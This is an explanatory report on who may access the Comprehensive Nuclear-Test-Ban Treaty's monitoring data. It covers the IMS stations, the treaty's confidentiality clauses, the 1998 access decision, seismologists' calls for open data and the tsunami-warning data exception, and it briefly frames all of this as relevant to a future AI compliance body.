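# Access to the nuclear test ban's monitoring data, and what it suggests for AI monitoring

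## The monitoring network and who receives its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whether for weapons or any other purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in 1996. To check that nobody breaks the ban, its signatories have built a worldwide network of stations that record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactivity. An organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects the recordings and shares all of them with the signatories. It lets some scientists use part of them under contract and gives the general public almost none.

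Some proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) include a body that would check whether states and companies comply. That body would collect information that its members guard closely, so its designers would have to decide who can see which information. The CTBTO's members have faced that decision about their own monitoring data since the 1990s, under pressure from a tsunami, a reactor accident and several accusations of secret testing.

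### What the stations record

The test ban's monitoring network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete, or 337 facilities in all, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. The CTBTO certifies that each facility meets technical requirements before counting it as part of the working system. At the end of 2025 it had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, or 307 facilities, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The table shows these counts and the average share of data that certified stations delivered in 2024, which comes from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

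| Type of facility | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 | 96% (particles) |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 | – |

Seismic stations record waves that travel through the earth, and they provide most of the evidence on underground tests, the only kind any state has carried out since 1980. Analysts use the arrival times and size of the waves at several stations to calculate where and when an event happened, how strong it was and roughly how deep. They can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by the shape of the waves, because an explosion pushes outward in all directions while an earthquake comes from two blocks of rock sliding past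 each other. They cannot tell from seismic records alone whether the explosive was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion in a mine produces much the same waves.

Eleven hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans. That is enough because low-frequency sound crosses whole ocean basins with little loss. Six of them use underwater microphones, and the other five are seismic stations on or near the coast that pick up ocean sound after it strikes land. Infrasound stations measure tiny changes in air pressure from sound too low for people to hear. An explosion in the atmosphere sends this sound out over thousands of kilometres. Volcanoes and meteors also make infrasound, and whales turn up in the ocean recordings. Both kinds of station help to locate a blast in the sea or the air, but like the seismic stations, they can't reliably distinguish a nuclear explosion from another large one.

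Only the radionuclide stations can show whether an explosion was nuclear. They draw air through filters and measure radioactive particles, and 40 of them are also meant to have equipment for detecting radioactive noble gases, chiefly xenon. The CTBTO had certified 26 of those gas systems at the end of 2025. The gases matter because rock traps most of the particles from an underground test, while xenon can seep out through cracks. But reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts have to know the normal background before they can call a reading unusual. The CTBTO has moved transportable gas detectors around Japan partly to measure that background. Analysts also can't tell from a radionuclide measurement alone where the material came from. And a well-sealed underground test may leak too little gas for any station to detect, so the absence of xenon does not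 prove that no test took place.

### How small an explosion the network can detect

Specialists describe the sensitivity of such a network by its detection level, the size above which they expect it to register an explosion anywhere in the world. In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, Robert Floyd (2026), the CTBTO's executive secretary, puts this level at the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb.

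The figure is approximate. Stations near a test site may detect a much smaller blast, and a tester can muffle a blast that would otherwise stand out by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The figure also applies to detection, which is easier than identification. Two or three stations may register a weak tremor without giving analysts enough data to determine its cause. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, including very small ones that the network may miss.

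Larger nuclear explosions are easier to detect and locate. The CTBTO's 2025 background document compares the first of North Korea's six declared tests, in 2006, with the last, in 2017. Twenty-two stations detected the 2006 explosion, which had a seismic magnitude of 4.08 on the CTBTO's scale, and 189 detected the 2017 one, at 6.07. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means the ground motion was about a hundred times as large in 2017. The area within which analysts could place the source shrank from 880 to 109 square kilometres. Part of the improvement came from stations that the CTBTO certified between the two tests, so it can't all be attributed to the larger blast. Precise locations matter because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. If an estimate were much less precise than the one from 2006, inspectors could search only part of the area.

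### From a station to a government

If a state explodes a small device in a tunnel, the waves reach the primary seismic stations within minutes, and these stations send their recordings to Vienna continuously. Each station is owned and operated by the state where it stands. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities, runs them and sends the results to Vienna, as Floyd told Elena Chernenko (2026) in *It worries me when states contemplate a return to nuclear testing*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The CTBTO thus relies on its members to keep the recordings coming. Its private communications network uses satellite, cellular and land links, and attaches a digital signature and a time stamp to the data so that recipients can tell whether somebody has tampered with them.

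The recordings go to the International Data Centre (IDC), an office at the CTBTO's headquarters. According to the CTBTO's web page *International Data Centre*, computers first look for signals in each station's data separately. They then try to work out which signals from different stations belong to the same event, which is harder. One hour after the event, the IDC issues a first automatic list, based on the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. It may then request data from the auxiliary seismic stations, which transmit only when asked. A second list at four hours adds those data and the infrasound signals, and a third at six hours adds any data that have arrived since.

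The software that produces the automatic lists sometimes joins unrelated signals or misses a weak event. Human analysts therefore review the results, and within two days of the event the IDC issues the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which gives its account of what happened, where and when.

Radioactive material moves with the wind, so it may reach a station days or weeks after the explosion, long after analysts have finished with the seismic signals. Sampling, measurement, transmission and automatic processing then take at least two more days, and an expert-reviewed report is ready about three days after the station collected the sample. To work out where the material came from, analysts use atmospheric transport modelling. They run weather data backwards to find the regions the air could have come from. They can also run it forwards from a suspected test site to predict which stations should detect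 something. If the region they find includes the tunnel and the timing fits, the case that the explosion was nuclear becomes strong.

This process produces three kinds of material, with different access rules. Raw data are the recorded waveforms and the measured spectra of radioactivity. IDC products are the results the centre derives from raw data, such as the event lists, the Reviewed Event Bulletin and the radionuclide reports. Screened bulletins are IDC products made by applying standard criteria, as the treaty allows, to filter out events that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear, such as an earthquake too deep for anyone to have drilled there. Many small events stay in a screened bulletin only because too few stations recorded them for the criteria to apply, so it is not a list of suspected tests.

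Raw data are far more useful than a bulletin for checking a finding, because an independent seismologist can use the waveforms to repeat the analysis and possibly reach a different answer. Someone with just the bulletin has to accept or doubt the IDC's answer.

### Who has access

Every signatory state has the right to all of the raw data and products. The CTBTO describes the data as belonging to its member states and undertakes to supply it to them equally and on time. The IDC forwards recordings in near real time, so a state with a good connection does not have to wait for the bulletins. Scientists outside governments can apply for some data through a separate contract scheme. The treaty's confidentiality clauses bind the staff in Vienna.

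Within a state, the recipient is usually a National Data Centre (NDC), an institution that the government names to receive and analyse the data. Often it is the national earthquake institute or the radiation monitoring agency, and sometimes several institutions share the job. Only authorized users can log in. According to the CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*, each state nominates its own users on an official form, which its diplomatic mission or designated contact point submits. These users can then get IMS data, IDC products, software and figures on station performance through the portal. A university seismologist therefore needs her government to nominate her, and it may have no reason to do so.

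In August 2025 the CTBTO counted around 2,000 authorized users from 153 states, while another 34 signatories had no access. It also reported that some of the states with access made little use of it. Its communications network connects more than 100 National Data Centres and national tsunami warning centres, but this combined figure doesn't show how many are data centres. To help more states use the data, the CTBTO donates computers, trains staff and distributes free analysis software called "NDC in a box". Since 2022, 17 states have set up or revived a data centre under this programme, including Somalia and Latvia in 2025.

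Governments thus have an equal right to the data but differ in their ability to use them. Those with experienced seismologists, and perhaps their own satellites and seismic stations, can check the IDC's findings against other evidence. Others depend on the IDC's bulletins or on what a better-equipped ally chooses to share.

### Who makes the rules and who judges

The treaty has not entered into force, and will do so only 180 days after all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of these ratifications are missing. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew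 its ratification in 2023. Overall support is still very wide. Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 was the 179th, and 188 states had signed by November, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

Strictly speaking, the CTBTO does not exist yet. The body in Vienna, though people call it the CTBTO, is a Preparatory Commission that the signatories set up in November 1996 to build the verification system and have it ready when the treaty takes effect. Its policy-making body, the plenary, consists of all the signatory states, which the CTBTO calls States Signatories, and a secretariat of about 340 staff does the daily work. The network and the IDC run provisionally. A group of 250 experts rehearsed an on-site inspection in the Namibian desert in November 2026, but no state can request a real one before the treaty enters into force.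 Until then, the CTBTO's contribution to a dispute over a suspected test consists almost entirely of data and analysis.

The treaty leaves it to the states, not the secretariat, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The IDC can report that an explosion of a certain size took place at a certain spot, and that a station later found xenon that could have come from there. Each government decides what to conclude from that and whether to accuse anyone. This division makes sense because an accusation is a political act with consequences that no technical office could handle. But it also means that governments, which have an interest in the answer, receive the full evidence and control most of what others learn of it.

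Noah Mayhew and Benedict Höfter's *Navigating the CTBTO*, a guide from a research institute in Vienna, describes how the Commission decides. One working group of member states prepares decisions on budget and administration, and another, Working Group B, prepares those on verification. Both send recommendations to the plenary. All of these bodies aim for consensus, so in ordinary business members look for a text to which nobody objects. They can still hold votes, but a state that falls a year behind on its contributions loses its vote.

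The oversight extends to technical details. When the secretariat wanted analysts to start their review from the output of a newer machine-learning program, NET-VISA, it first took the plan to Working Group B, which approved it in 2025. Members disagree about what the network's provisional status implies. Some argue that the network exists only for testing until the treaty takes effect and does not need full maintenance before then. Others reply that neglect would cost more later and that the stations already produce valuable data. The rules on who may see those data go through the same bodies, so a few members, or even one, can block a proposal to widen access.

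## The treaty's confidentiality clauses and the 1998 decision on access

Before the Commission's members wrote their access rules, the treaty's negotiators had dealt with data in Article II, which sets up the organisation, and Article IV, which covers verification. The text, which the CTBTO publishes as *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), promises generous access, but only to states, and imposes strict duties of confidentiality.

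### Rights and duties in the treaty text

Article IV, paragraph 18 gives every State Party (a state bound by the treaty) a right to all data that reach the IDC. Under paragraph 14, the secretariat must make all raw and processed data and all reports available to every State Party (14(e)) and give them "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything it has stored (14(f)). Here "open" describes how easily States Parties can get at the archive, and the right does not extend to anyone else.

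Other provisions help poorer states to use this right. The organisation pays for sending each state its choice of standard products, and the secretariat must share its data-processing techniques on request. Equal access is useful when one state accuses another of a secret test, because both states and every other member can examine the same recordings.

Article II, paragraph 6 requires the organisation to work in the least intrusive way that still achieves its purpose and to ask only for information it needs. It must also take every precaution to protect what it learns about civil and military activities and facilities. Article IV, paragraph 7 lets a state protect sensitive installations and prevent disclosure of confidential information unrelated to the treaty. Paragraph 8 requires all necessary measures to protect information about civil and military activities obtained during verification.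 Paragraph 9 requires the organisation to share what it obtains with all States Parties, subject to paragraph 8.

Under Article II, paragraph 7, a state must treat as confidential whatever it receives "in confidence" from the organisation, and may use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the treaty. Article IV, paragraph 14(e) explicitly applies this rule to the monitoring network, making each state responsible for using IMS data in line with the rule and with paragraph 8. Each state must also respect paragraph 13, under which the treaty must not hamper the peaceful development of atomic energy.

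A government can't tell from these clauses alone whether it may publish a seismic recording. The duty in Article II covers only data that a state receives in confidence, and neither article settles whether station recordings are received that way. The cross-reference in 14(e) suggests that the negotiators expected at least some of them to be. But if the secretariat sent out ordinary seismic recordings without requiring confidentiality, a ministry could post them on a website without breaching Article II. It therefore fell to the Commission to decide which data states would receive in confidence.

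Paragraph 8 of Article IV is harder to interpret because its wording is so broad. Quarry blasts are civil activities, and seismic stations record them all the time. If paragraph 8 covered those recordings, paragraph 9 would allow the secretariat to withhold them from states, contrary to their right of access under paragraph 18. Paragraph 8 fits on-site inspections much better. Inspectors looking for a test site might pass a missile factory, and the host state needs to be assured that they will not disclose what they saw. If that is the clause's main purpose, it gives only weak support for keeping routine station data from the public.

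None of these paragraphs gives scientists, journalists or citizens a right to the data, or forbids the organisation to publish it.

### The clause on scientific exchange

Article IV, paragraph 10 is the only provision that seems to favour outsiders. It bars interpreting the treaty as "restricting the international exchange of data for scientific purposes". Seismologists have taken this as grounds for releasing all IMS data to everyone. The Commission's practice fits a narrower reading, that the clause protects exchange among scientists through other channels but does not stop the Commission from restricting what its own data centre releases.

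Paragraph 10 has a purpose even on the narrower reading, which gives no one access to the archive in Vienna. A university that runs its own seismometers needs no permission from a test-ban treaty to share the recordings. But many seismic stations in the IMS had belonged to national and international earthquake programmes for years before they joined, as the CTBTO noted in a 2001 report. Paragraph 10 rules out the argument that, once such a station joins, its recordings become treaty data and the host must stop sharing them.

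The broader reading has the opposite weakness, since it goes further than the clause's wording supports. Paragraph 10 limits how people may interpret the rest of the treaty but does not oblige anyone to provide anything. Where the negotiators wanted the secretariat to provide data, as in 14(f), they spelled out the duty and named the recipients. The treaty states no such duty to a seismologist who requests data from the secretariat.

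A scientist who was refused data would have a good answer if the secretariat said the confidentiality clauses compelled it to refuse. The secretariat would be interpreting the treaty as restricting scientific exchange, which paragraph 10 rules out. Paragraph 18 also helps her, because it uses almost the same phrase, "the international exchange of data", for the official exchange among states through the IDC. If the phrase means the same in both places, paragraph 10 covers IMS data too, and governments may use those data for science despite the limit in Article II. The treaty thus leaves members free to open the archive to scientists or keep it closed. Keeping it closed is a policy choice, which they could change without amending the treaty.

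### Five years of open data

The members had seen an open system in operation before they decided on access in 1998. From 1976 to 1996, a Group of Scientific Experts met in Geneva to work out how states could verify a test ban. It met under the Conference on Disarmament, the forum that negotiated the treaty. More than 50 countries took part, and every report needed unanimous agreement. Robert North and Richard Stead, who worked at the American research centre that hosted the group's last experiment, tell the group's history in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*.

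In the group's first trial, in 1984, participants sent measurements by telex. The next trial added short pieces of the recordings themselves and used four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The centres' results were so hard to reconcile that the experts concluded a single centre would be better. Governments had long objected to exchanging continuous recordings in real time, even with one another. North and Stead attribute the end of those objections to rapid political change around the end of the Cold War.

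The Group of Scientific Experts' Third Technical Test, or GSETT-3, began full operation on 1 January 1995. A prototype data centre in Arlington, which the US defence department sponsored, collected and processed the data. On 13 January it opened a public web page. Users could also subscribe to data and bulletins or request them through AutoDRM, an automatic system that replied by email. Over five years the centre received data from more than 200 facilities and issued reviewed bulletins that listed 99,212 events. It added underwater sound and radioactivity data in 1996 and infrasound in 1998, which brought its coverage to all four technologies.

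The treaty's adoption in 1996 did not end this arrangement. *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) recommended continuing the GSETT-3 activities until the end of the year, on the same voluntary basis as before. By 1999 the centre was publishing even more. *Global Seismic Threshold Monitoring* (Taylor and Kvaerna, 1999) described a new service on the centre's public website that showed daily how well the network could detect seismic events. Such results could help a state planning a secret test, because they would indicate when and where the network was least sensitive.

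American officials presented this openness as a strength of the treaty. In October 1999 Richard Gustafson, who managed the project, told a State Department writer that all of the centre's data were on its website (Porth 1999, *Prototype Center Paves Route for Monitoring Test Ban Treaty*). He contrasted the "totally transparent" treaty with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants and restricts access to its data. But he explained the contrast by every state's right to all the data, and described public access as available "in the meantime", until the treaty entered into force.

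Earthquake researchers gained a good deal from the open bulletins. The US National Earthquake Information Center began using the prototype centre's measurements in 1995, and the number of events with a magnitude in its catalogue jumped that year. The International Seismological Centre, which merges reports from agencies around the world, found fewer events that the other agencies had all missed, especially in the southern oceans. The bulletins were still open when India and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in May 1998. An independent analysis in *Science* that September, which Porth cites, concluded that the centre had monitored the tests effectively and on time.

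### The decision of November 1998

The Commission held its seventh session in Vienna from 9 to 13 November 1998. A one-page *Draft decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998) is dated 9 November, the opening day. On the closing day, the Commission attached the final text to its report as *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998). The decision's full title limits it to "the period of the Preparatory Commission".

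A separate decision was necessary because the treaty's articles on data grant access to States Parties, and there are none until the treaty takes effect. The Commission had to decide what data the signatories could have in the interim, without knowing how long it would last. It has now lasted almost 28 years.

The decision attracted little notice. The CTBTO (1998) reported on the session in a press release that led with the budget of 74.7 million dollars and went on to radionuclide stations, laboratory procedures and inspection equipment, but did not mention the decision on access. According to the release, the IDC would give the data to the signatories "for final analysis". Seventy-nine signatories attended, as did Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons six months earlier and had not signed, as an observer.

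The centre in Arlington kept its website open to the public through 1999, probably because it was still an American facility taking part in a voluntary experiment. On 20 February 2000 the IDC in Vienna took over producing bulletins and distributing data, and GSETT-3 ended. North and Stead record that on 14 April the Arlington centre provided a secure web server for products dated after 20 February, and that on 21 April it restricted the email request system for the same products. Both steps applied only to later material, so a researcher could use the January 2000 bulletin freely but needed a government's nomination for the March one.

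Many governments were slow to use a right that the Commission had reserved for them. By the middle of 2001, in the first full year after the handover, 48 of 161 signatories had nominated a total of 340 users, according to the CTBTO's report of that year. The new satellite network that carried the data was "closed, secure and inaccessible to any other organization". Seismologists who had used the same kind of data a year earlier could not log in. At the end of 2006 there were 808 users and 94 accounts for signatories (CTBTO 2007).

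In its report for 2002, the International Seismological Centre (ISC, 2002) announced that the Commission had approved Working Group B's recommendation to release seismic measurements from the reviewed bulletins for 2000 and 2001. According to the CTBTO, those bulletins contained 39,815 events. The ISC merged them into its public catalogue. But the CTBTO did not plan to release anything from 2002 onwards until the Commission had agreed on a general data policy that also covered recordings and non-seismic data. The release showed that members could agree to publish processed results after some time had passed, but that they moved slowly, since even two years of old earthquake measurements needed the approval of the full Commission.

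Researchers today get IMS data from the CTBTO only under contract. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* reported that in March 2005 the Commission approved a trial release to tsunami warning organisations.

### The seismologists' reply

Within a year of the decision, the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics, which brings together national committees of earth scientists, asked for the opposite policy. Its *Resolutions of the Union and of the Associations* (1999), from its meeting in Birmingham, include a request for "open, free, and undelayed access" to all raw and processed waveform data from the network. The union wanted the IDC to pass the data on to other seismological data centres, and it encouraged the IMS to join an existing federation of open seismic networks. It based the request on paragraph 10 and on the data's value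 for research, education and assessing earthquake and tsunami hazards. The request did not cover the radionuclide measurements, which are the most likely to embarrass the operator of a nuclear plant.

The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America went further on 6 October 1999, in a joint statement that the American Institute of Physics published as *American Geophysical Union Statement on Monitoring the Test Ban Treaty* (1999). The two societies, with about 4,000 seismologists between them, called for a broad interpretation of paragraph 10 and asked the CTBTO to release all IMS data "without any restriction or delay". They issued the statement while the US Senate was debating whether to approve the treaty, and used most of it to argue that verification would work. In their view, confidence in catching a violation came from combining national intelligence, the IMS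 and the work of many independent scientists around the world. If that is right, restricting access to the data weakens verification, because the independent scientists have less evidence to work with.

The societies have kept to this position. They reaffirmed the statement in 2003, 2007 and 2012 and revised it in 2017, according to the Seismological Society of America's *SSA, AGU Reaffirm Position Statement on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test Ban Treaty* (2017). The AGU's later *Position Statement on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* calls for "the broadest interpretation" of the paragraph and for distribution to all potential users.

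Neither the union nor the two societies answered the states' reasons one by one. Those reasons are spread across the treaty and the CTBTO's explanations of its work, and some are stronger than others.

### The states' reasons

The treaty text gives most support to the worry about unrelated civil and military activity, which the stations do record. Porth mentions gold mine explosions and space shuttle launches among the events that the prototype centre identified, and North and Stead report that infrasound stations detected rocket launches. A government might well not want newspapers to have a running record of its missile tests. Radioactivity measurements could also reveal that a reactor or a medical isotope factory had released more than its operator admitted.

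Restricting the data to signatories does little to protect a state from its military rivals. Russia, China and the United States have all signed, so each is entitled to the recordings from the others' territory. The restriction keeps information from the public, from companies and from the few states that have not signed, so it may protect a government from embarrassment or preserve access as a reward for signing. It also hides less in seismology than in the other technologies, because the ISC used readings from more than 2,500 seismic stations for its 1999 catalogue, compared with the 170 planned for the IMS, and researchers could already download many recordings from open networks.

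A more practical reason is that host states own the stations, although Article IV, paragraph 17 places the network under the secretariat's authority. A host that objected strongly to publication could let its station fall into disrepair, and the secretariat could do little about it. That alone gives some value to a rule that every host can accept.

Ownership does not have to lead to secrecy, though, because joint owners can agree to publish. The members have a joint claim to the data because their organisation helps pay for the stations. Under paragraph 19 it pays to establish, run and maintain most types of station, and for the auxiliary seismic stations it pays mainly for upgrades and for getting the data to Vienna. The United States covers about 20 percent of the CTBTO's operating expenses, according to the AGU. States from every part of the world took part in GSETT-3 even though anyone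 with an internet connection could read the results. This is encouraging but not decisive, because participation was voluntary and temporary, and a government may refuse the same openness under a permanent obligation.

The CTBTO most often stresses that **judgement belongs to states**. Its web page on its data centre links each signatory's full access to the data with its right to make the final judgement on a suspicious event. If outsiders had the same data at the same time, they could publish a verdict before a foreign ministry had compared the recordings with its satellite pictures. Ministers would then face demands to accuse another state or explain why they had not.

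Publishing the data would not give outsiders the legal right to demand an inspection or impose a sanction, and a government could ignore a professor who announced that a tremor was an explosion. Governments would, however, lose control over when the public argument happens and what evidence is part of it. A government that wants to investigate quietly before it speaks has a fair complaint about that, but the treaty was never meant to serve a government's interest in keeping an ally's violation secret.

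The remaining reason, that **outsiders may raise false alarms**, has the least support in the treaty's text. Under Article IV, states must not abuse the right of verification or make unfounded or abusive requests for inspection. These rules bind only governments, but the argument applies the same concern to outsiders. A state has up to 48 hours to reply to a formal request for clarification, while a mistaken claim on the internet can reach every news agency within an hour.

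The prototype centre's experience partly supports this worry. According to North and Stead, its analysts rejected about half of the events the software had put together, and about a tenth of the events in the reviewed bulletin were ones the software had missed. In May 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently, and their bulletins differed mainly in events near the limit of what the network could detect, which is where a small or muffled test would fall. An amateur working from an automatic list could easily find "events" that never happened.

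This is a good argument for holding back the automatic lists for the few days until analysts have reviewed them, but a much weaker one for permanently closing the reviewed bulletins and the recordings. Secrecy can also make a false alarm harder to correct, because the closed data may be the only evidence that someone has misread data from an open station. During the five open years the public could see the centre's results, including events that later proved doubtful. North and Stead mention two database failures and two winter storms from those years but no false alarm by an outsider, though they were writing an engineering history and might have left one out.

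### Floyd's claim that the data are not secret

On 18 March 2024, CTBTO executive secretary Robert Floyd told the United Nations Security Council about the network's data streaming to Vienna around the clock and added: "That data isn't secret" (Floyd 2024, *Statement From CTBTO Executive Secretary Dr Robert Floyd*). He explained that all signatories can have it, including every state then on the Council.

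The claim is accurate for governments, and it describes something unusual in arms control. Members of the Council who disagree on most other matters can look at the same recordings. Gustafson had made the same point in 1999 with his comparison to the IAEA. When he called the treaty transparent, though, the public could also download the data. By the time Floyd spoke, transparency meant access for states only.

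Even among states, a right to the data does not guarantee access, since 34 signatories have no authorised users. The CTBTO (2026) wants its programme for national data centres, which Floyd mentioned to the Council, to enable every signatory to access and analyse the data. For people outside government, the claim does not hold in the ordinary sense of the word. A journalist in Paris has no right under the treaty to see a recording from a French station, although an authorised official in Moscow can open it.

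## The first exception, for tsunami warning centres

Tsunami warning centres were the first outsiders to receive the network's current recordings. For years the members had discussed sharing data for science and disaster relief, with little result. Then the tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, and within ten weeks the members agreed to a trial.

### What Vienna recorded in December 2004

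Signals from the earthquake off northern Sumatra that caused the tsunami reached 78 IMS stations within seconds to minutes, according to a CTBTO statement issued ten days later, *Northern Sumatra Earthquake and the Subsequent Tsunami on 26 December 2004* (2005). At least seven signatories in the affected region, including Indonesia and Thailand, had National Data Centres that received data from Vienna. India, one of the countries hit hardest, could not receive the data because it had not signed the treaty.

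The IDC's computers produced their first event list about two hours after the earthquake, which was their normal schedule at the time. By then the waves had devastated the coast of Sumatra and were reaching Thailand and Sri Lanka. The CTBTO said that it had set this schedule for testing a verification system, and that the signatories could decide how to use the data.

The statement also listed what a reliable tsunami alarm needs and the IMS lacked. Someone has to work out quickly how the fault moved, because a fault that lifts the sea floor pushes up the water above it, while one that slides sideways usually does not. Pressure sensors in the ocean have to confirm that a wave exists, and the alarm then has to reach officials who can clear the beaches. The Indian Ocean had no such system. The IAEA noted that many networks registered the earthquake, but that nobody could issue an adequate warning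 without a regional organisation.

The confidentiality rules were therefore not a major cause of the disaster, since Indonesia and Thailand were entitled to the recordings and had data centres to receive them. But once governments decided to build a warning system for the Indian Ocean, it made sense to ask whether the IMS could supply it with data.

### From a trial to a standing arrangement

At a special session on 4 March 2005, the Commission instructed the secretariat to find out which data would be useful to national authorities and to tsunami warning organisations recognised by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency (full text in CTBTO 2005). The secretariat could run technical tests with recordings from selected primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations and, on request, auxiliary seismic ones. It also had to examine the legal position, the cost and the effect on confidentiality,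 and report to Working Group B at a meeting that began on 29 August. Under the decision, this work "must not divert or change the task" of building the verification system.

According to the CTBTO's annual report for 2005, the secretariat was forwarding test data to centres in Japan, Hawaii and Malaysia by the end of the year. The Arms Control Association had expected a final decision that summer, but the trial continued for another year. Working Group B recommended a long-term arrangement on 8 September 2006 (CTBTO 2006), and the plenary endorsed it at its session of 13 to 17 November. The CTBTO (2006) reported that the centres in the trial had confirmed that the data helped them identify dangerous earthquakes and warn people faster.

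At the same session, members discussed North Korea's first nuclear test, which had taken place five weeks earlier. The stations were meant to detect such tests, but members still went ahead with the release.

The formal agreements took longer. The secretariat completed a standard agreement in October 2007. Japan signed in August 2008, and the Philippines and Australia had signed by mid-September, according to Philstar's *RP, Australia sign tsunami warning agreements* (2008). In 2010 the CTBTO and UNESCO formalised their own cooperation in a separate agreement.

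### Who receives which data, and on what terms

The CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007) contains the contract and the text of the 2006 decision. A warning centre first needs UNESCO's approval. It then fills in forms that name the stations and channels it wants and the internet address where the secretariat should send the data. The Commission has authorised the secretariat to sign the standard agreement on its behalf, so members do not have to negotiate a new text for each centre.

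For data from hydroacoustic and primary seismic stations, a centre needs only its agreement with the secretariat. For an auxiliary seismic station, the host state must also consent. It can consent in advance for all centres, or decide each time a centre writes to it through the secretariat. This step probably exists because tsunami centres want a continuous feed, which auxiliary stations do not normally send. The 2006 decision does not cover infrasound or radionuclide stations.

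Tsunami warning centres receive raw recordings and do their own calculations, so they don't have to wait for the IDC's event lists. Once recordings reach the IDC, its computers forward them to the centres automatically, as the CTBTO's *Seismic shift* describes.

The agreement limits what a centre can do with the data:

- It may use them only for tsunami warning and must not pass them on.
- It must keep them strictly confidential, though it may issue warnings based on them.
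- It needs the Commission's written permission before it shares scientific work on tsunamis that discloses the data in recognisable form.

The confidentiality duty continues after the agreement ends. Either side can end the agreement with three months' notice, and it ends at once if UNESCO withdraws its approval. If the treaty enters into force, the agreement lapses unless the states bound by the treaty decide to continue it.

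The Commission supplies the data free of charge but "as is", and takes no responsibility for their quality or timeliness. Verification always has priority, and according to the 2007 text, the organisation did not have staff on duty around the clock. A government could not sensibly base its warning system on this feed alone.

By December 2025, 23 centres in 22 countries had signed, the latest in Peru (CTBTO, 2025). There were nine recipients in March 2011. The CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* lists the countries, which include Russia, the United States, Japan and Indonesia, and reports that 164 seismic and hydroacoustic stations record the data.

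All 22 countries have signed the treaty. The 2006 decision requires UNESCO's approval and does not mention the treaty status of the centre's country, but in practice member states designate the centres and UNESCO then approves them. India is still not among the 22. It can benefit from a warning that a centre elsewhere bases on IMS data, but its own centre has no agreement with the treaty organisation in Vienna.

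The exception has widened the permitted uses of the data more than it has widened the group of countries that receive them. The governments of all 22 countries were already entitled to every recording. The exception gave them a direct feed to the agency that needed the data, and clear permission to use the data for a purpose outside the treaty.

### How much time the data gain

The CTBTO, which supplies the data, claims that they arrive up to three minutes earlier than most data from other sources. It has reported an average delay of 30 seconds, at a time when about 100 of its seismic stations were serving 14 centres. Tibor Tóth, then the executive secretary, wrote in the September 2012 issue of the CTBTO's magazine *Spectrum* that after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile on 27 February 2010, about 20 seismic stations got their data to Vienna in less than a minute. The tsunami then destroyed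 a station that had contributed data, on an island some 600 kilometres off the Chilean coast.

Three minutes matter a great deal on a coast near the earthquake, where the first wave may arrive within half an hour. They matter much less on distant coasts such as Hawaii's, which the first waves from Japan took about seven hours to reach in 2011.

How much a centre gains from IMS data also depends on what other data it has. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii relies mainly on established networks, such as the Global Seismographic Network, and on a growing number of stations that others contribute (Sardina, Koyanagi and Weinstein, 2020, *Baseline Assessment of the Importance of Contributions from Regional Seismic Networks*). Anyone can download recordings from the Global Seismographic Network. The IMS is a useful supplement for a centre with such sources, but a centre with few stations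 of its own probably gains more.

The seismic data help with accuracy as well as speed. The CTBTO's *One year after Fukushima* (2012) records that Wendy Watson-Wright, who headed UNESCO's oceanographic commission, praised the data's reliability and quality at a meeting that year. She pointed out that accurate warnings also avoid unnecessary evacuations.

### Japan, 11 March 2011

When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011, data from about 20 seismic and hydroacoustic stations went directly to seven warning centres, including those in Japan and Hawaii (CTBTO, 2011). A hydroacoustic station at Wake Island, in the middle of the Pacific, recorded the rupture of the earth's crust and later the tsunami as it passed over the instruments.

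The Japan Meteorological Agency, the only body that issues tsunami warnings to the Japanese public, put out its first one at 14:49, about three minutes after the earthquake. *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (Ozaki, 2011) reports that the agency had estimated the magnitude at 7.9, using a quick method that underestimates earthquakes much above 8. The agency raised the warnings at 15:14 and 15:30 because buoys off the coast had measured a larger wave than it expected. The first large waves reached the coast at around 15:30. The agency arrived at a magnitude of 8.8 only at 17:30, using seismic recordings from overseas, after it had already raised the warnings.

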